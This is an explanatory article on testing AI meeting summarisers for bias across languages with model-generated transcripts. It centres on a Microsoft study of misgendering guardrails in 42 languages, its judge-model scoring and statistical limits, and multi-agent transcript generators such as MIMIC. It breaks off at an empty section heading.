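# Testing AI for bias across languages with model-generated meeting transcripts

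## Why bias tests for meeting software use invented meetings

An AI meeting summariser records a conversation, turns the speech into text and writes a short account of what people said, decided and promised to do. Zoom and Microsoft Teams both offer one. A bias test checks whether the software treats some people worse than others because of their gender, accent, ethnic origin or another personal attribute. The software might credit a woman's proposal to a man, or call her "he".

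Developers who want to test meeting software for bias in many languages rarely have enough natural transcripts (written records of real conversations) that they are allowed to use. Some therefore use synthetic transcripts, which are conversations written by a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, with no recorded speech behind them. Testers also choose the speakers in an invented meeting, so they know things about them that a recording may not reveal.

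### From speech to summary

In 2025, most summarisers still used two programs in sequence. *Summarizing Speech* (Retkowski, Züfle and colleagues, 2025) describes how a speech recogniser transcribes the audio and a second model, now often a language model, condenses the text. The software also has to work out who spoke when, which engineers call diarisation, and match the voices to names. Newer designs go straight from audio to summary.

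Meeting software can put a speaker at a disadvantage at any stage. Accents, dialects and switching between languages make speech harder to recognise, and recognisers make more mistakes with some groups of speakers than with others. If the recogniser transcribes "fifteen thousand" as "fifty thousand", the summariser, which receives only the text, will probably repeat the error under the speaker's name.

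Even when the recogniser gets the words right, the software often attributes them to the wrong person. For *OSynth*, a project of the notetaking company Otter.ai, Porada, Tripathi and colleagues (2026) generated English meetings with synthesised audio and had two commercial systems list the tasks agreed and who was to do them. Given only the meeting's audio, a system built on OpenAI models named the right person 49% of the time, and one built on Google's Gemini models 7%. Adding slides, emails and voice samples of the participants raised the figures to 69% and 63%. The scores are averages over all speakers, so they show how much room there is for unfair treatment but not whether any took place.

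Omission is harder to spot because a summary of an hour-long meeting has to leave out nearly everything that was said. If it leaves out non-native speakers' remarks more often than other people's, the summary can be unfair even when every sentence in it is accurate.

Writing about a speaker often requires a pronoun and, in many languages, a gendered noun, adjective or verb form. The summariser can contradict a gender that the transcript makes clear, or assume one without evidence, as when it calls an unnamed surgeon "he". The error may also start before the summarising step. Retkowski and colleagues note that software that has confused two speakers goes on to use the wrong pronouns for them.

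A synthetic transcript enters this chain after speech recognition. It can therefore expose omissions, wrong genders and some misattribution, but it can't reveal mishearing unless the tester also turns the text into audio.

### What a fairness test needs

To show that meeting software is biased, a tester needs meetings that are alike in everything that affects a summary except who the speakers are. If women's remarks take up a third of the summaries of a company's meetings, the software may not be the cause. Women may have done a third of the talking, or they may have mostly attended meetings with little to summarise.

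The tester also has to know which participants are women. The tester can't guess this from first names, because guessing gender from names is one of the faults under test.

A bias test also needs enough cases. If a summariser gives 5% of speakers the wrong gender, a tester who looks at 20 speakers has a 36% chance of seeing no errors ($0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$). Distinguishing a 5% error rate in one group from a 10% rate in another takes about 430 speakers per group, on the usual conventions (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real difference). For two groups in 40 languages, that comes to more than 34,000 speakers. Even this figure is too low, because the calculation wrongly treats speakers in the same meeting as independent cases.

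### The recorded meetings open to researchers

Researchers have published a handful of natural meeting corpora (collections of recordings or transcripts). The figures below come mainly from the survey by Retkowski and colleagues. The AliMeeting figures, and the hours for AMI and MeetingBank, come from Porada and colleagues.

| Corpus | Language | Size | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI | English | 100 hours | Role-played design meetings, plus some natural ones |
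| ICSI | English | 75 meetings, 72 hours | Research teams at one institute |
| QMSum | English | 232 meetings | AMI and ICSI meetings, plus parliamentary committees |
| MeetingBank | English | About 1,300 meetings, 3,579 hours | City councils |
| ELITR | English and Czech | 166 meetings | Technical projects and parliament |
| AliMeeting | Chinese | 119 hours | Several domains |

*You need to MIMIC to get FAME* (Kirstein, Khan and colleagues, 2025) adds FREDSum, a set of hand-transcribed French political debates, to these corpora. It describes the non-English material as sporadic, which seems fair because there is one corpus with some Czech, one in Chinese, and one in French that isn't really meetings. The English corpora also overlap, because 137 of QMSum's 232 meetings are AMI meetings.

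Most of the meetings in the AMI corpus are invented too. Carletta (2006) explains in *Announcing the AMI Meeting Corpus* that about a third of the recordings are of meetings that would have happened anyway. In the rest, people played members of a fictitious design team; according to Idiap's *AMI Meeting Corpus* page, they worked in groups of four on a new kind of remote control. The researchers chose role-play because it let them control what the participants knew and wanted, and because strangers don't have years of shared history. They included the natural meetings so that others could develop a method on the controlled ones and then check whether it also worked on natural ones. Synthetic transcripts go further in giving up naturalness for control, since no people take part in the meetings.

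Few of the corpora have the speaker labels a fairness test needs, though the one from the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) in Berkeley comes close. Its documentation lists 53 speakers, most of whom reported their sex, age and regional dialect. But the speaker codes record sex only as "m" or "f", and 67 of the 75 meetings belong to three weekly series whose participants changed slowly, so the corpus can't provide hundreds of independent cases.

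Anonymisation, the usual remedy for privacy worries, makes bias testing harder. The named entities in ELITR's transcripts are anonymised, but a tester needs the names to check whether a summariser guesses gender from them.

Another drawback is that current language models may have been trained on AMI, ICSI and MeetingBank, as Porada and colleagues point out. A model could then do well on these datasets partly from memory. Newly written meetings avoid this problem. For *A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach to Addressing Misgendering in LLM Applications*, Sitaram, de Wynter and colleagues (2025) wanted transcripts in 42 languages and dialects with the speakers' genders known. They found no suitable dataset, so they had a model write 20 transcripts per language.

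### Privacy and the law

A company that sells a summariser may well have more of its customers' meetings on its servers than all these corpora combined, but using them raises confidentiality and privacy concerns. Meetings contain confidential personnel matters, corporate strategy, trade secrets and remarks that could later look incriminating, as ABC News reported in *AI notetakers promise easy meeting recaps, but some professionals question their use* (2026), an Associated Press story. Lawyers worry that a conversation with a client may lose its legal privilege once an outside company holds a copy. Many notetakers also derive a voiceprint, a biometric profile of the voice, for each speaker, and privacy advocates suspect that companies do so without consent.

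Companies and researchers can still use real meetings. According to the same story, some companies train their models on confidential transcripts. At ICSI, every participant signed a consent form and could review the transcripts, and the team removed only five and a half minutes of speech from 72 hours. But researchers recording their own weekly meetings can easily ask each other for permission. A summariser's customers are strangers to the company that makes it, and their meetings include guests who never agreed to anything with that company. In *Synthetic Meeting Generation System with Optional Reference-Grounding*, Karetka, Ondrejova and colleagues (2026) say they generate meetings because real ones are sensitive, privacy-restricted data. Kirstein and colleagues also cite intellectual property and the cost of manual annotation.

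European Union law pushes in the same direction. The AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence, originally let only the providers of "high-risk" systems process especially sensitive personal data to find and correct bias. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced that provision (Article 10(5)) with a broader one, Article 4a, which also covers the providers of other AI systems and the organisations that use them. An ordinary meeting summariser is probably not high-risk, so its maker would rely on this extension to process such data.

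A company may process sensitive data only if this is strictly necessary to deal with biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to lead to unlawful discrimination. The task must also be one that "cannot be effectively fulfilled by processing other data, including synthetic or anonymised data". The company must record why other data would not do, delete the sensitive data afterwards, and not pass them to other parties, which seems to rule out sending them to another firm's model for grading. Article 4a creates no duty to look for bias outside high-risk systems. EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, complains in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the Omnibus weakens or complicates the safeguards on sensitive data. According to the regulation's preamble, the old safeguards carry over unchanged. As written, the conditions in Article 4a look as tight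 as before, but many more organisations can now invoke the exception.

So whether synthetic transcripts can measure a given bias matters legally as well as scientifically. If they can measure it effectively, a company is not allowed to use its customers' sensitive data instead.

The annotated text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 4a*, gives the list of sensitive data from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The list includes ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs, trade-union membership, health, sexual orientation and biometric data that serve to identify a person, but not gender. A test that only compares men with women may therefore not need the exception, although the GDPR's ordinary rules still cover the transcripts. But a natural transcript contains whatever people happened to say, so a recording of a hospital team or a union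 branch will contain sensitive data whatever the tester is looking for.

### Knowing the answer in advance

An invented meeting gives the tester ground truth by construction, meaning facts about the speakers that are certain because the scenario fixed them before the model wrote the transcript. If the scenario makes the ward nurse, Dana, a woman, then a summary that calls Dana "he" is wrong, and the tester can tell without asking a participant. But the model may fail to follow its instructions or write a conversation in which Dana's gender never comes up, so someone still has to check that the transcript and the scenario agree.

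Testers can also use invented meetings to build a counterfactual pair, two inputs that differ only in one attribute of a person. For example, two transcripts of a budget meeting might be identical except that the finance director is Maria, referred to as "she", in one and Mario, referred to as "he", in the other. If the summary credits Mario with the savings plan but leaves Maria's out, the only difference in the input that could explain this is gender or the name that signals it. Language models' output varies from run to run, so a careful tester summarises each version several times. Real meetings happen only once, so recordings never come in such pairs, though a tester can edit a natural transcript to make one.

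Neither device guarantees a good test. Construct validity is whether a test measures what it is said to measure. A test that counts how often each speaker's name appears in the summary, for example, may be presented as measuring whether women get credit for their ideas when it really measures who chaired the meeting. External validity is whether the result holds outside the test, here in real meetings. A summariser that gets every gender right in short, tidy, invented conversations may still fail on a recorded call in which six people interrupt one another and nobody uses names.

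### Four claims that a test can support

How valid a test must be depends on what the tester wants to conclude from it. The least demanding of four possible conclusions is that a fault exists, which one sound example can establish. If colleagues in the transcript call a speaker "she" and the summary uses "he", the summariser has the fault, and it doesn't matter much whether the meeting was typical as long as a similar one could occur. A test that finds no errors proves far less, because a summariser with a 5% error rate could easily get 20 speakers right.

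A developer may instead want to know whether version A of a summariser is better than version B, where B might be the same model with a guardrail, an extra instruction meant to prevent a certain error. Both versions can summarise the same transcripts, so many oddities of the transcripts affect them equally and cancel out. But not always. Imagine that the two versions give speakers the wrong gender at these rates, depending on whether the transcript makes the gender clear:

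| | Gender unclear | Gender clear | Test set, half unclear | In use, 5% unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 20% | 1% | 10.5% | 1.95% |
| Version B | 10% | 3% | 6.5% | 3.35% |

B does better on the test set but worse in actual use. The numbers are made up, but this can happen whenever a change helps in one kind of meeting and hurts in another, and the test set contains too many of the first kind.

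Comparing languages is harder still. Two versions of a summariser can be given the same transcript, but Polish and Turkish need separate ones. Even if the scenario is the same, the model that writes the transcripts may write better Polish than Turkish, and whoever grades the summaries may be better at spotting errors in one language than the other. Turkish also has a single pronoun for "he" and "she", so a Turkish summary has fewer places where a wrong gender could appear. A lower error count in Turkish might then reflect the grammar rather than fairer treatment.

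The last claim is that errors occur at a certain rate in use, say in 2% of customers' meetings. The rate in use is a weighted average,

$$R = \sum_k w_k r_k,$$

where $r_k$ is the error rate in meetings of kind $k$ and $w_k$ is the share of such meetings among all those that customers hold. To estimate it, a tester has to get both the error rates and the shares right. In the table, version A's error rate for each kind of meeting is the same on the test set as in use, and the overall figure is still more than five times too high.

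The system that Karetka and colleagues propose can generate meetings that follow chosen distributions of length and number of attendees, or hold such values fixed to reproduce a particular case. Fixed values are useful for finding faults, while matching the distributions of real meetings is a step towards estimating how often faults occur. A company can probably measure the length and attendance of its customers' meetings without reading them. But it can learn only from natural meetings how often a speaker's gender stays unclear or people talk over one another.

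## A study of misgendering in 42 languages

Misgendering means referring to someone by a gender that isn't theirs. Sitaram and colleagues at Microsoft ran what is probably the most detailed test of it on synthetic transcripts. They posted drafts in March and May 2025 and published the study that November at EMNLP, a large conference on language technology.

The team wanted to know whether a summariser misgenders people less often when its prompt contains a guardrail written for the language of the meeting. The study mainly compares two versions of one summariser, so it gives less direct evidence about particular languages or about error rates in use.

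A single guardrail wouldn't have worked for all languages. An English writer who doesn't know someone's gender can use "they", but many languages have no accepted equivalent, and others hardly need one.

### Guardrails from style guides and native speakers

Sitaram and colleagues started with the inclusive writing advice in the style guides their company uses to adapt the application to each language. An outside agency then recruited ten native speakers per language, who rated their agreement with the advice from 1 to 5 and commented on it. The average rating was 4.2, compared with 4.7 for English.

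Hebrew had the lowest rating the team reports (3.4), followed by the German of Germany (3.7) and Switzerland (3.8). The Germans and Swiss mostly disagreed about the asterisk in words like "Kolleg*innen", which covers colleagues of any gender. Some wanted it, while others pointed out that the council that regulates German spelling hasn't accepted it. The team kept the asterisk but added that the model should use it sparingly, and only when the user has already used it. Speakers of several other languages, including a Croatian who compared the project to fitting "a jet engine onto a Harley-Davidson", also expected resistance.

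This much consultation is unusual. *Queer NLP* (Weber, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 86 papers on language technology and LGBTQIA+ people and found that 77% dealt with English and few involved the people affected. The Microsoft study does much better on language coverage but only somewhat better on involving the people affected. With ten respondents in each of 42 languages, the 2% who described themselves as non-binary amount to about eight people.

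The survey also measured whether speakers liked the advice, not whether it worked. Russian and Ukrainian speakers rated the advice 4.5 and Spanish speakers rated it 4.7, all above average. But gender mistakes rose in all three languages when the team later turned the guardrails on.

The German guardrail, which the team prints in full, suggests why a guardrail's approval might not match its effect. Nearly all of it explains how to write about people in general, such as "users" or "managers", without implying that they are men. Only the last line covers real individuals, and it recommends using the pronouns they prefer. The guardrail is sensible advice for a software manual, but a meeting summary is almost entirely about particular people.

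### Writing and correcting the meetings

The researchers wrote 20 scenarios, each with a topic and a list of participants, and used the same 20 in every language. The settings include hospitals, schools, workplaces and conversations between friends. In one scenario, a man, a woman and a person whose gender nobody could readily identify discuss the launch of a soap brand and the revenue they expect from it. Other scenarios include non-binary or genderfluid participants. The transcripts and summaries then came about as follows:

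1. The May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o received a scenario and a language, and wrote the transcript.
2. GPT-4o, now with a different prompt and the role of "verifier", compared the transcript with the scenario. If a participant had the wrong gender, or a gender that the scenario had left open, it rejected the transcript and explained why.
3. The generator rewrote rejected transcripts using this feedback. The team went round the loop three or four times per language, until the verifier had passed most of the transcripts.
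4. Native speakers checked all 20 and corrected them where necessary, which produced the gold transcripts.
5. GPT-4o summarised each gold transcript twice, once with the guardrail in its prompt and once without.

The fourth step is the most valuable part of the design, because GPT-4o may well miss contradictions between a Welsh or Lithuanian transcript and its scenario, and a native speaker is much less likely to miss them.

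But the team asked the correctors only to make the genders consistent, with special attention to the participant whose gender was supposed to stay unclear. Sitaram and colleagues wrote in the first draft that they accepted edits that lost some of the meaning. They dropped that sentence from the revised draft without saying that the procedure had changed.

The verifier's job was just as narrow. According to the main text, it checked both the topic and the genders, but its prompt in the appendix mentions only the genders. No person or model was asked to check whether colleagues would really talk like this. This gap matters for misgendering because people in a meeting mostly address each other as "you", and an English transcript can go on for pages without revealing anyone's gender. A writer who has to make two people's genders obvious and keep a third person's hidden will produce a different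 sort of conversation.

The loop may also have made the test easier. It keeps transcripts in which GPT-4o can identify the genders correctly, and the summariser the team tested was also GPT-4o.

### How many languages the study covers

The 42 "languages and dialects" include English, two varieties each of German, French, Dutch and Portuguese, and Chinese counted twice, once for each script. The team wrote guardrails for all 42 but could afford to have people score the summaries in only 27. It chose those 27 to represent the different language families.

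The paper is inconsistent about which languages the work on transcripts covered. In the abstract, Sitaram and colleagues write that the guardrails reduce misgendering "across all languages" and that the dataset covers 42. Their list of languages marks 27, including English, as part of the work on transcripts. But Hebrew, which is unmarked, appears in the human scoring results, and Thai and Vietnamese, also unmarked, appear in the results from the judge model (the language model that also scored the summaries).

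The percentages fit yet another count, 26 languages. The team reports that gender mistakes fell in 54% of languages and that quality rose in 65%. Those figures match 14 and 17 languages out of 26, but no whole number out of 27 gives either one. Perhaps the team left out English because it was the baseline.

These discrepancies are small and don't threaten the main result, but they make it unclear exactly which languages the averages cover. The phrase "all languages" also goes well beyond the human evidence, which covers about two-thirds of the 42 languages.

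### Scores and results

Three native speakers per language scored each summary in three ways:

- **Gender mistake:** 1 if the summary gives someone a different gender from the one in the transcript, otherwise 0. Calling a non-binary person "he" counts.
- **Gender assumption:** 1 if the summary gives someone a gender for which the transcript holds no evidence, otherwise 0.
- **Quality:** 0, 1 or 2, for completeness, grammar and fluency. Raters ignored anything to do with gender here.

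| | Without guardrail | With guardrail | Languages that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries with a gender assumption | 70% | 24% | 96% |
| Summaries with a gender mistake | 26% | 14% | 54% |
| Average quality | 1.7 | 1.8 | 65% |

Gender assumptions fell substantially, and in nearly every language (96%), though elsewhere the team writes that they fell in all of them. Quality didn't drop, which had been a reasonable worry because a model that tries hard to avoid gender can write stilted sentences.

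A summary can assume someone's gender only if the transcript leaves it open. So if raters applied the definition correctly, at least 70% of the transcripts had a participant whose gender was left open. The team deliberately included these participants, so the 70% figure would be far lower in a company where colleagues constantly refer to each other as "he" and "she".

The scores are also rates per summary, not per person. A summary that misgenders one participant counts the same as one that misgenders everybody, and a meeting with more participants offers more chances for an error. For example, if every meeting had three people of known gender and errors occurred independently, a 26% rate per summary would correspond to about 10% per person ($1 - 0.74^{1/3} \approx 0.10$).

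Gender mistakes are the more serious fault, because the summariser's input contained the right answer. The change in these mistakes varied widely between languages. If they fell by 12 points on average but in only 14 of 26 languages, the average fall in those 14 must have been at least 22 points. Arabic, Czech, Welsh and Korean were among the languages with large falls, while Spanish, Hungarian, Dutch and Ukrainian had small rises. Sitaram and colleagues also describe the rise in Russian as slight in the main text, but they call it "very large" in the caption to the chart of these scores.

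The paper doesn't explain the Russian result. The guardrail may have pushed the model towards masculine nouns that Russian also uses for people in general, and raters may have read these as calling a woman a man. Two Russian speakers had already raised concerns in the survey. One thought that gender-neutral wording might offend people, and the other found plural pronouns for a single person very unnatural. A developer who had looked only at the average would have shipped a guardrail that made things worse for Russian speakers.

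### Agreement between raters

Human scores are only useful if different people give the same ones. Simple percentages of agreement are misleading here because raters often agree by luck. If two raters each reported a gender mistake in a random 14% of summaries without reading them, both would answer "no mistake" for 74% of the summaries ($0.86^2$) and "mistake" for another 2% ($0.14^2$), so they would agree 76% of the time.

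Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected by chance,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. If the two raters agreed on 90% of the summaries, kappa would be $(0.90 - 0.76)/(1 - 0.76)$, or about 0.58. The same percentage can give different kappas, depending on how common each answer is. When two readers classified a sample of the papers in the survey by Weber and colleagues, agreement of about 90% gave a kappa of 0.79 on one question and 0.62 on another.

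Agreement between the human raters in the Microsoft study averaged 0.75 on a weighted version of kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. It was highest for gender assumptions (0.82) and lowest for quality (0.63). If 0.75 is the plain average of the three scores, agreement on gender mistakes was about 0.80. So native speakers mostly agree on whether a summary misgenders someone, which makes misgendering easier to measure.

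GPT-4o also scored the summaries. Its agreement with the majority of the human raters was 0.42 for gender assumptions, 0.14 for gender mistakes and 0.03 for quality.

A kappa of 0.14 is poor. Suppose the human majority and GPT-4o each found a mistake in 20% of the summaries, the human average over the two versions. They would agree on 68% of the summaries by chance, and a kappa of 0.14 would mean they agreed on about 72%. GPT-4o would then have caught about three in ten of the mistakes people found, compared with two in ten for random guessing.

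The judge model's errors also affected the conclusions. It reported fewer gender mistakes with the guardrail in Spanish, Hungarian, Russian and Ukrainian, where the human raters found more. It overcounted mistakes in Welsh. It also found slight increases in Italian, Indonesian, Vietnamese and Thai, but the team reports no human-scored increases in those languages. Without human raters, the team would have missed the problem in Russian.

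The judge model and the human raters may disagree partly because their instructions differ. The judge's prompt defines a gender mistake as a mix-up between male and female, while the raters' definition includes non-binary people. A summary that calls a non-binary engineer "she" is therefore a mistake under the raters' definition but arguably not under the judge's. The kappa for quality probably understates the agreement, because nearly all summaries scored close to 2 and kappa tends to be low when almost every answer is the same.

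The team also had GPT-4o compare the two summaries of each transcript side by side and pick the better one. On quality, it tended to pick whichever summary came first, which makes those results useless. On both gender assumptions and gender mistakes, it preferred the summary with the guardrail in every language. But the prompt for gender mistakes, as printed, uses the same criterion as the one for gender assumptions, which is whether a summary assumes someone's gender without evidence. Unless the appendix contains a copying error, the comparison for gender mistakes therefore measured gender assumptions a second time.

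Sitaram and colleagues conclude that nobody should rely on judge models alone for this kind of work, and their data fully support this conclusion. Hackenbuchner (2025), in *GENDEROUS*, also found that human annotation was still needed after trying a judge model on gender in translations from English into Greek, German, Spanish and Dutch.

### What the summary prompt asked for

The study's biggest problem is an instruction in both versions of the prompt that produced the summaries: "Name and specify the gender of all participants first."

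When the transcript gives no clue to a participant's gender, a model asked to state it can either guess, which counts as a gender assumption, or not follow the instruction as written and put something like "gender not stated". The 70% therefore measures, at least in part, how often GPT-4o followed the instruction. The fall to 24% with the guardrail shows that a guardrail can largely override an instruction that invites guessing. The study can't show how much the guardrail would help a summariser that hadn't been asked for genders.

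The instruction was deliberate, because the judge model's prompt for quality says that the summary has to include names and genders. The team doesn't give a reason. One may be that stating genders allows misgendering to appear even in languages without gendered pronouns, such as Turkish and Finnish. But this creates errors that an ordinary Turkish summary would never contain.

The instruction could increase or reduce gender mistakes. Listing everyone's gender gives the model more opportunities to get one wrong, but the instruction may also make it attend more closely to the evidence.

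A second difficulty with the comparison is that the guardrail version contains both the native speakers' advice and a sentence telling the model to follow it to avoid gender mistakes and assumptions. That sentence alone might have caused much of the difference between the versions. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) gave six open models short English prompts about people with, say, a moustache or long hair, and varied whether the prompt mentioned gender and whether it contained an instruction. Mentioning gender had the larger effect in most of the models. Together, the two changes made the models favour "they" more and "he" less. These tiny artificial tasks in one language show that a few words about gender can change a model's choice of pronoun, but not whether mentioning gender makes a summary more or less accurate.

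A third version of the summariser, with only a request to avoid gender mistakes and assumptions, would have separated the two effects. Without it, the study shows that the whole package reduces gender assumptions, but not that consulting 420 native speakers contributed. The consultation might still be worthwhile, because speakers who read the summaries every day will care whether the wording sounds natural and whether it offends anyone.

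Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, also handles the task differently. According to a Microsoft support page, it can take pronouns from people's profiles when it writes meeting recaps, and otherwise uses the person's name or a neutral pronoun such as "they". The study's summariser had no such profiles. Sitaram and colleagues don't name the application they had in mind, so it's unclear whether it was Copilot.

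Misgendering happens in real summaries. On Zoom's user forum, a customer posting as ivy1 (2024) complained of having to correct attendees' genders by hand, in a thread titled *AI companion misgendering attendees*. In another thread there, *Pronouns in Zoom AI Companion Meeting Summary*, a user whose profile gave "she/her" reported that the summary still used "he". A third customer passed on a message from Zoom's support staff, who said that the language model picks the pronouns when a user hasn't set or shared any, and would probably pick masculine ones for a name like the customer's. These posts show that both faults occur outside the laboratory, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

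### How much 20 transcripts can tell

Suppose raters find gender mistakes in 5 of the 20 summaries in one language. The observed rate is 25%, close to the study's average without the guardrail. The usual way to express the uncertainty with so few cases is the Wilson interval,

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}},$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed rate, $n$ the number of summaries and $z = 1.96$ for a 95% interval. With $\hat p = 0.25$ and $n = 20$, it runs from about 11% to 47%. A language with a true rate of one in eight and a language with a true rate of nearly one in two could both easily produce this result. Having three raters per summary makes each score more reliable, but it doesn't add any meetings.

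Comparing the two versions within one language is somewhat easier because both summarise the same transcripts. If the guardrail has no effect, a summary whose score changes is as likely to get better as worse. Five changes would then all go in the same direction by chance about 6% of the time ($2 \times 0.5^5$), and six about 3% of the time. So to meet the usual 5% standard, at least six of the 20 summaries must change, all in the same direction, which is a difference of 30 percentage points. The small rises in Spanish, Hungarian, Dutch and Ukrainian are well below this threshold, and some of the falls in other languages are probably too small as well. The Russian rise might reach it, but with some 26 languages tested, about one could reach it by chance.

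Pooling the languages gives much narrower intervals. Twenty-seven languages with 20 transcripts each make 540 summaries per version. If these were independent, the interval for gender mistakes would be 22% to 30% without the guardrail and 11% to 17% with it. The intervals don't overlap, so the average improvement looks real.

The summaries aren't independent, however, because every language uses the same 20 scenarios. If the soap launch happens to confuse GPT-4o, it may do so in Czech, Korean and Arabic alike. Suppose that the scores of two summaries of the same scenario in different languages have a correlation of 0.1 (a made-up but modest value). The 540 summaries then carry about as much information as

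$$\frac{540}{1 + (27 - 1) \times 0.1} = 150$$

independent ones, and the intervals widen to 20–34% and 9–20%. The improvement probably survives this too, since the pairing of the summaries works in its favour. The fall in gender assumptions, at 46 points, is safe on any reasonable calculation.

More languages can't make up for the small number of scenarios. An average over 27 languages still covers only the same 20 situations, so anything in real meetings that those situations lack is missing from all 540 summaries.

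### The authors' case and later evidence

Sitaram and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset is small for each language, which they present as a tradeoff for using native speakers at every stage. They also note that they tested only one model in one application and left out whole language families, such as Bantu. Because the guardrails might increase misgendering in other software, they advise testing them before use. They say they aimed to show that one can reduce misgendering in many languages on a realistic budget, not to rank models.

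That is a fair defence of the size. Much larger tests exist, but they reach that size by making their items uniform. MISGENDERED, an English benchmark that *Do They Understand Them?* (2025) describes, has more than 3.8 million items, all made by filling templates with names and pronouns. Twenty conversations that a native speaker has read and corrected may well reveal more about a summariser than a million such sentences.

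The defence doesn't justify leaving out natural meetings entirely. Even a few recordings made with consent, in two or three languages, would have shown whether the guardrails also work on talk that nobody designed around gender. Mixed test sets are feasible. *MiTTenS* (Stella and Dev, 2024) tested misgendering in translation for 26 languages with handcrafted, synthetic and natural passages.

The closest thing to an outside check is *ProText* (Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple. The team paid 100 native English speakers from Ireland, India and the United States to write 640 short texts, mostly messages, emails and notes. In April 2025 the team had GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite each text once as journalism and once as humour, using prompts that didn't mention gender. When the original used "he" or "she", the models misgendered the person less than 5%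 of the time. When it used "they" or no pronoun, the models often added a gender, usually the stereotypical one, such as "he" for a doctor or "she" for a nurse. For neutral descriptions such as "healthcare worker", they used "he" more often than "she".

The Microsoft study's pattern of many more assumptions than mistakes also appears in texts written by people, without an instruction to state anyone's gender. This is decent evidence that the pattern isn't merely a product of synthetic transcripts or of that one prompt. The rates differ widely, though (under 5% versus 26%), and possible explanations include the other languages and the non-binary participants. The number of people in a text may also matter. Kotek and colleagues noticed that models sometimes confuse people's genders when a text mentions several people, as every meeting transcript does, while the Apple texts mostly concern one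 person.

Nobody seems to have repeated the 42-language test with a newer model, although GPT-4o is now several generations old. Sitaram and colleagues have released the guardrails, the transcripts, and the human and machine scores on GitHub under a permissive licence so that others can replicate the experiment. Scoring would be the expensive part, since GPT-4o proved unable to replace the native speakers in the study. The most informative rerun would use the same gold transcripts but delete the instruction to list everyone's gender.

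## Building realistic transcripts and testing whether people can tell

Sitaram and colleagues didn't check whether their transcripts sound like real meetings. Other researchers have made realism their main goal, using methods that range from a single prompt to software that generates a whole fictional company. Some have tested the results on human readers.

### One prompt for the whole meeting

The simplest method is to give a language model a topic and a list of participants and ask for the complete conversation. *A Survey on Recent Advances in Conversational Data Generation* (2024) calls this method "one go", in contrast to writing "turn by turn". The Microsoft team's generator used it too.

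Kirstein and colleagues paid $0.22 per meeting to generate transcripts with GPT-4o, and each meeting took about three minutes. But the transcripts were shallow. They repeated words and whole passages, and some included recitations from well-known texts such as the Bible. Speakers rarely took control of a topic, insisted on their own view or offered each other help.

One likely reason is that a single model writes all the parts and has access to every speaker's information. People in a meeting ask questions because a colleague has information they lack. The model has no such gaps to fill, so its characters tend to take turns reciting the same material.

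A model that writes a whole transcript at once may also fail to follow its instructions, which matters because a bias test needs the participants its scenario calls for. Penzo, Guerini and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Stop the Multi-Party! On Generating Synthetic Written Multi-Party Conversations with Constraints*, measured this in written group chats about controversial topics. They told four small open models to write chats of 15 messages among four to six speakers, with a fixed number of speakers for and against a statement. Each model wrote 102,600 chats in one pass and another 102,600 turn by turn.

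Meta's Llama 3.1 met all the requirements in 15% of the chats it wrote in one pass and 67% of those it wrote turn by turn. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5, the figures were 20% and 78%. Many of the failures involved the mix of opinions, which Llama got right in only 20% of one-pass chats, compared with 97% of turn-by-turn chats. A model that can't reliably produce two supporters and three opponents may also fail to produce two women and three men. Writing turn by turn didn't help Mistral's Ministral, which met all the requirements in 4% of one-pass chats and 1% of turn-by-turn chats. All four models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and today's large models probably follow such instructions much better.

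### MIMIC's cast of separate speakers

Kirstein and colleagues tried to solve the problem of the all-knowing author by having a separate copy of the model play each participant. Their system, MIMIC, borrows its seven stages from film production:

1. **Brainstorming.** A model reads a Wikipedia article and summarises an imaginary meeting about it.
2. **Casting.** The model invents participants, each with a job, a point of view and a way of speaking that includes favourite filler words. Each participant receives only the paragraphs of the article that match their expertise. They also get social roles from a list that two researchers drew up in 1948, such as "harmonizer" or "blocker".
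3. **Scripting.** The model divides the meeting into scenes and leaves room for digressions.
4. **Filming.** The copies talk, one to three sentences at a time. Each sees its own profile and paragraphs, a summary of earlier scenes and the current scene so far, but not the other participants' private material. Whoever has just spoken nominates the next speaker and may call a vote to end the scene, which takes a majority. After 50 turns without a vote, the system tells the group to wrap up.
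5. **Quality control.** A "director" model compares the scene with the plan and can order up to three reshoots.
6. **Special effects.** Each scene has a 25% chance of an interruption, such as a ringing phone or a technical problem.
7. **Editing.** A model cuts repetition and stiff wording and adds hesitations. It then looks for anything that still sounds machine-written and rewrites it.

The published example shows why the last stages exist. Four experts discuss an article on pandemics, and the first version is repetitive. The epidemiologist recommends "a seamless system where early detection leads to immediate action" three times. The special-effects stage then adds a ringing phone, and the virologist both apologises for the interruption and replies to the apology ("No problem at all!"). The editing stage gives that reply to a colleague and removes most of the repetition. The final version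 still sounds more like a panel discussion than a meeting. For example, the sociologist opens a remark with "From a sociological angle".

Using GPT-4o in all the roles, the team produced a dataset called FAME, which has 500 meetings in English and 300 in German. The meetings average about 6,200 words and five speakers. Each took half an hour to generate and cost $7.63, about 35 times as much as a meeting generated with a single prompt. Producing 20 meetings in each of 42 languages would therefore cost about $6,400 instead of $185. Native speakers' work is an extra expense with either method, so a tester needn't choose between them on price.

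MIMIC would need changes before testers could use it to test for misgendering. The speakers in the example have job titles instead of names, and their profile format has no gender field. Testers would have to add both, then give every copy each participant's name and gender. Otherwise, the copy playing the virologist might call the epidemiologist "he" when the scenario makes her a woman. The editing stage could also delete or change a pronoun, so testers would have to check the genders after it.

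### How raters scored FAME

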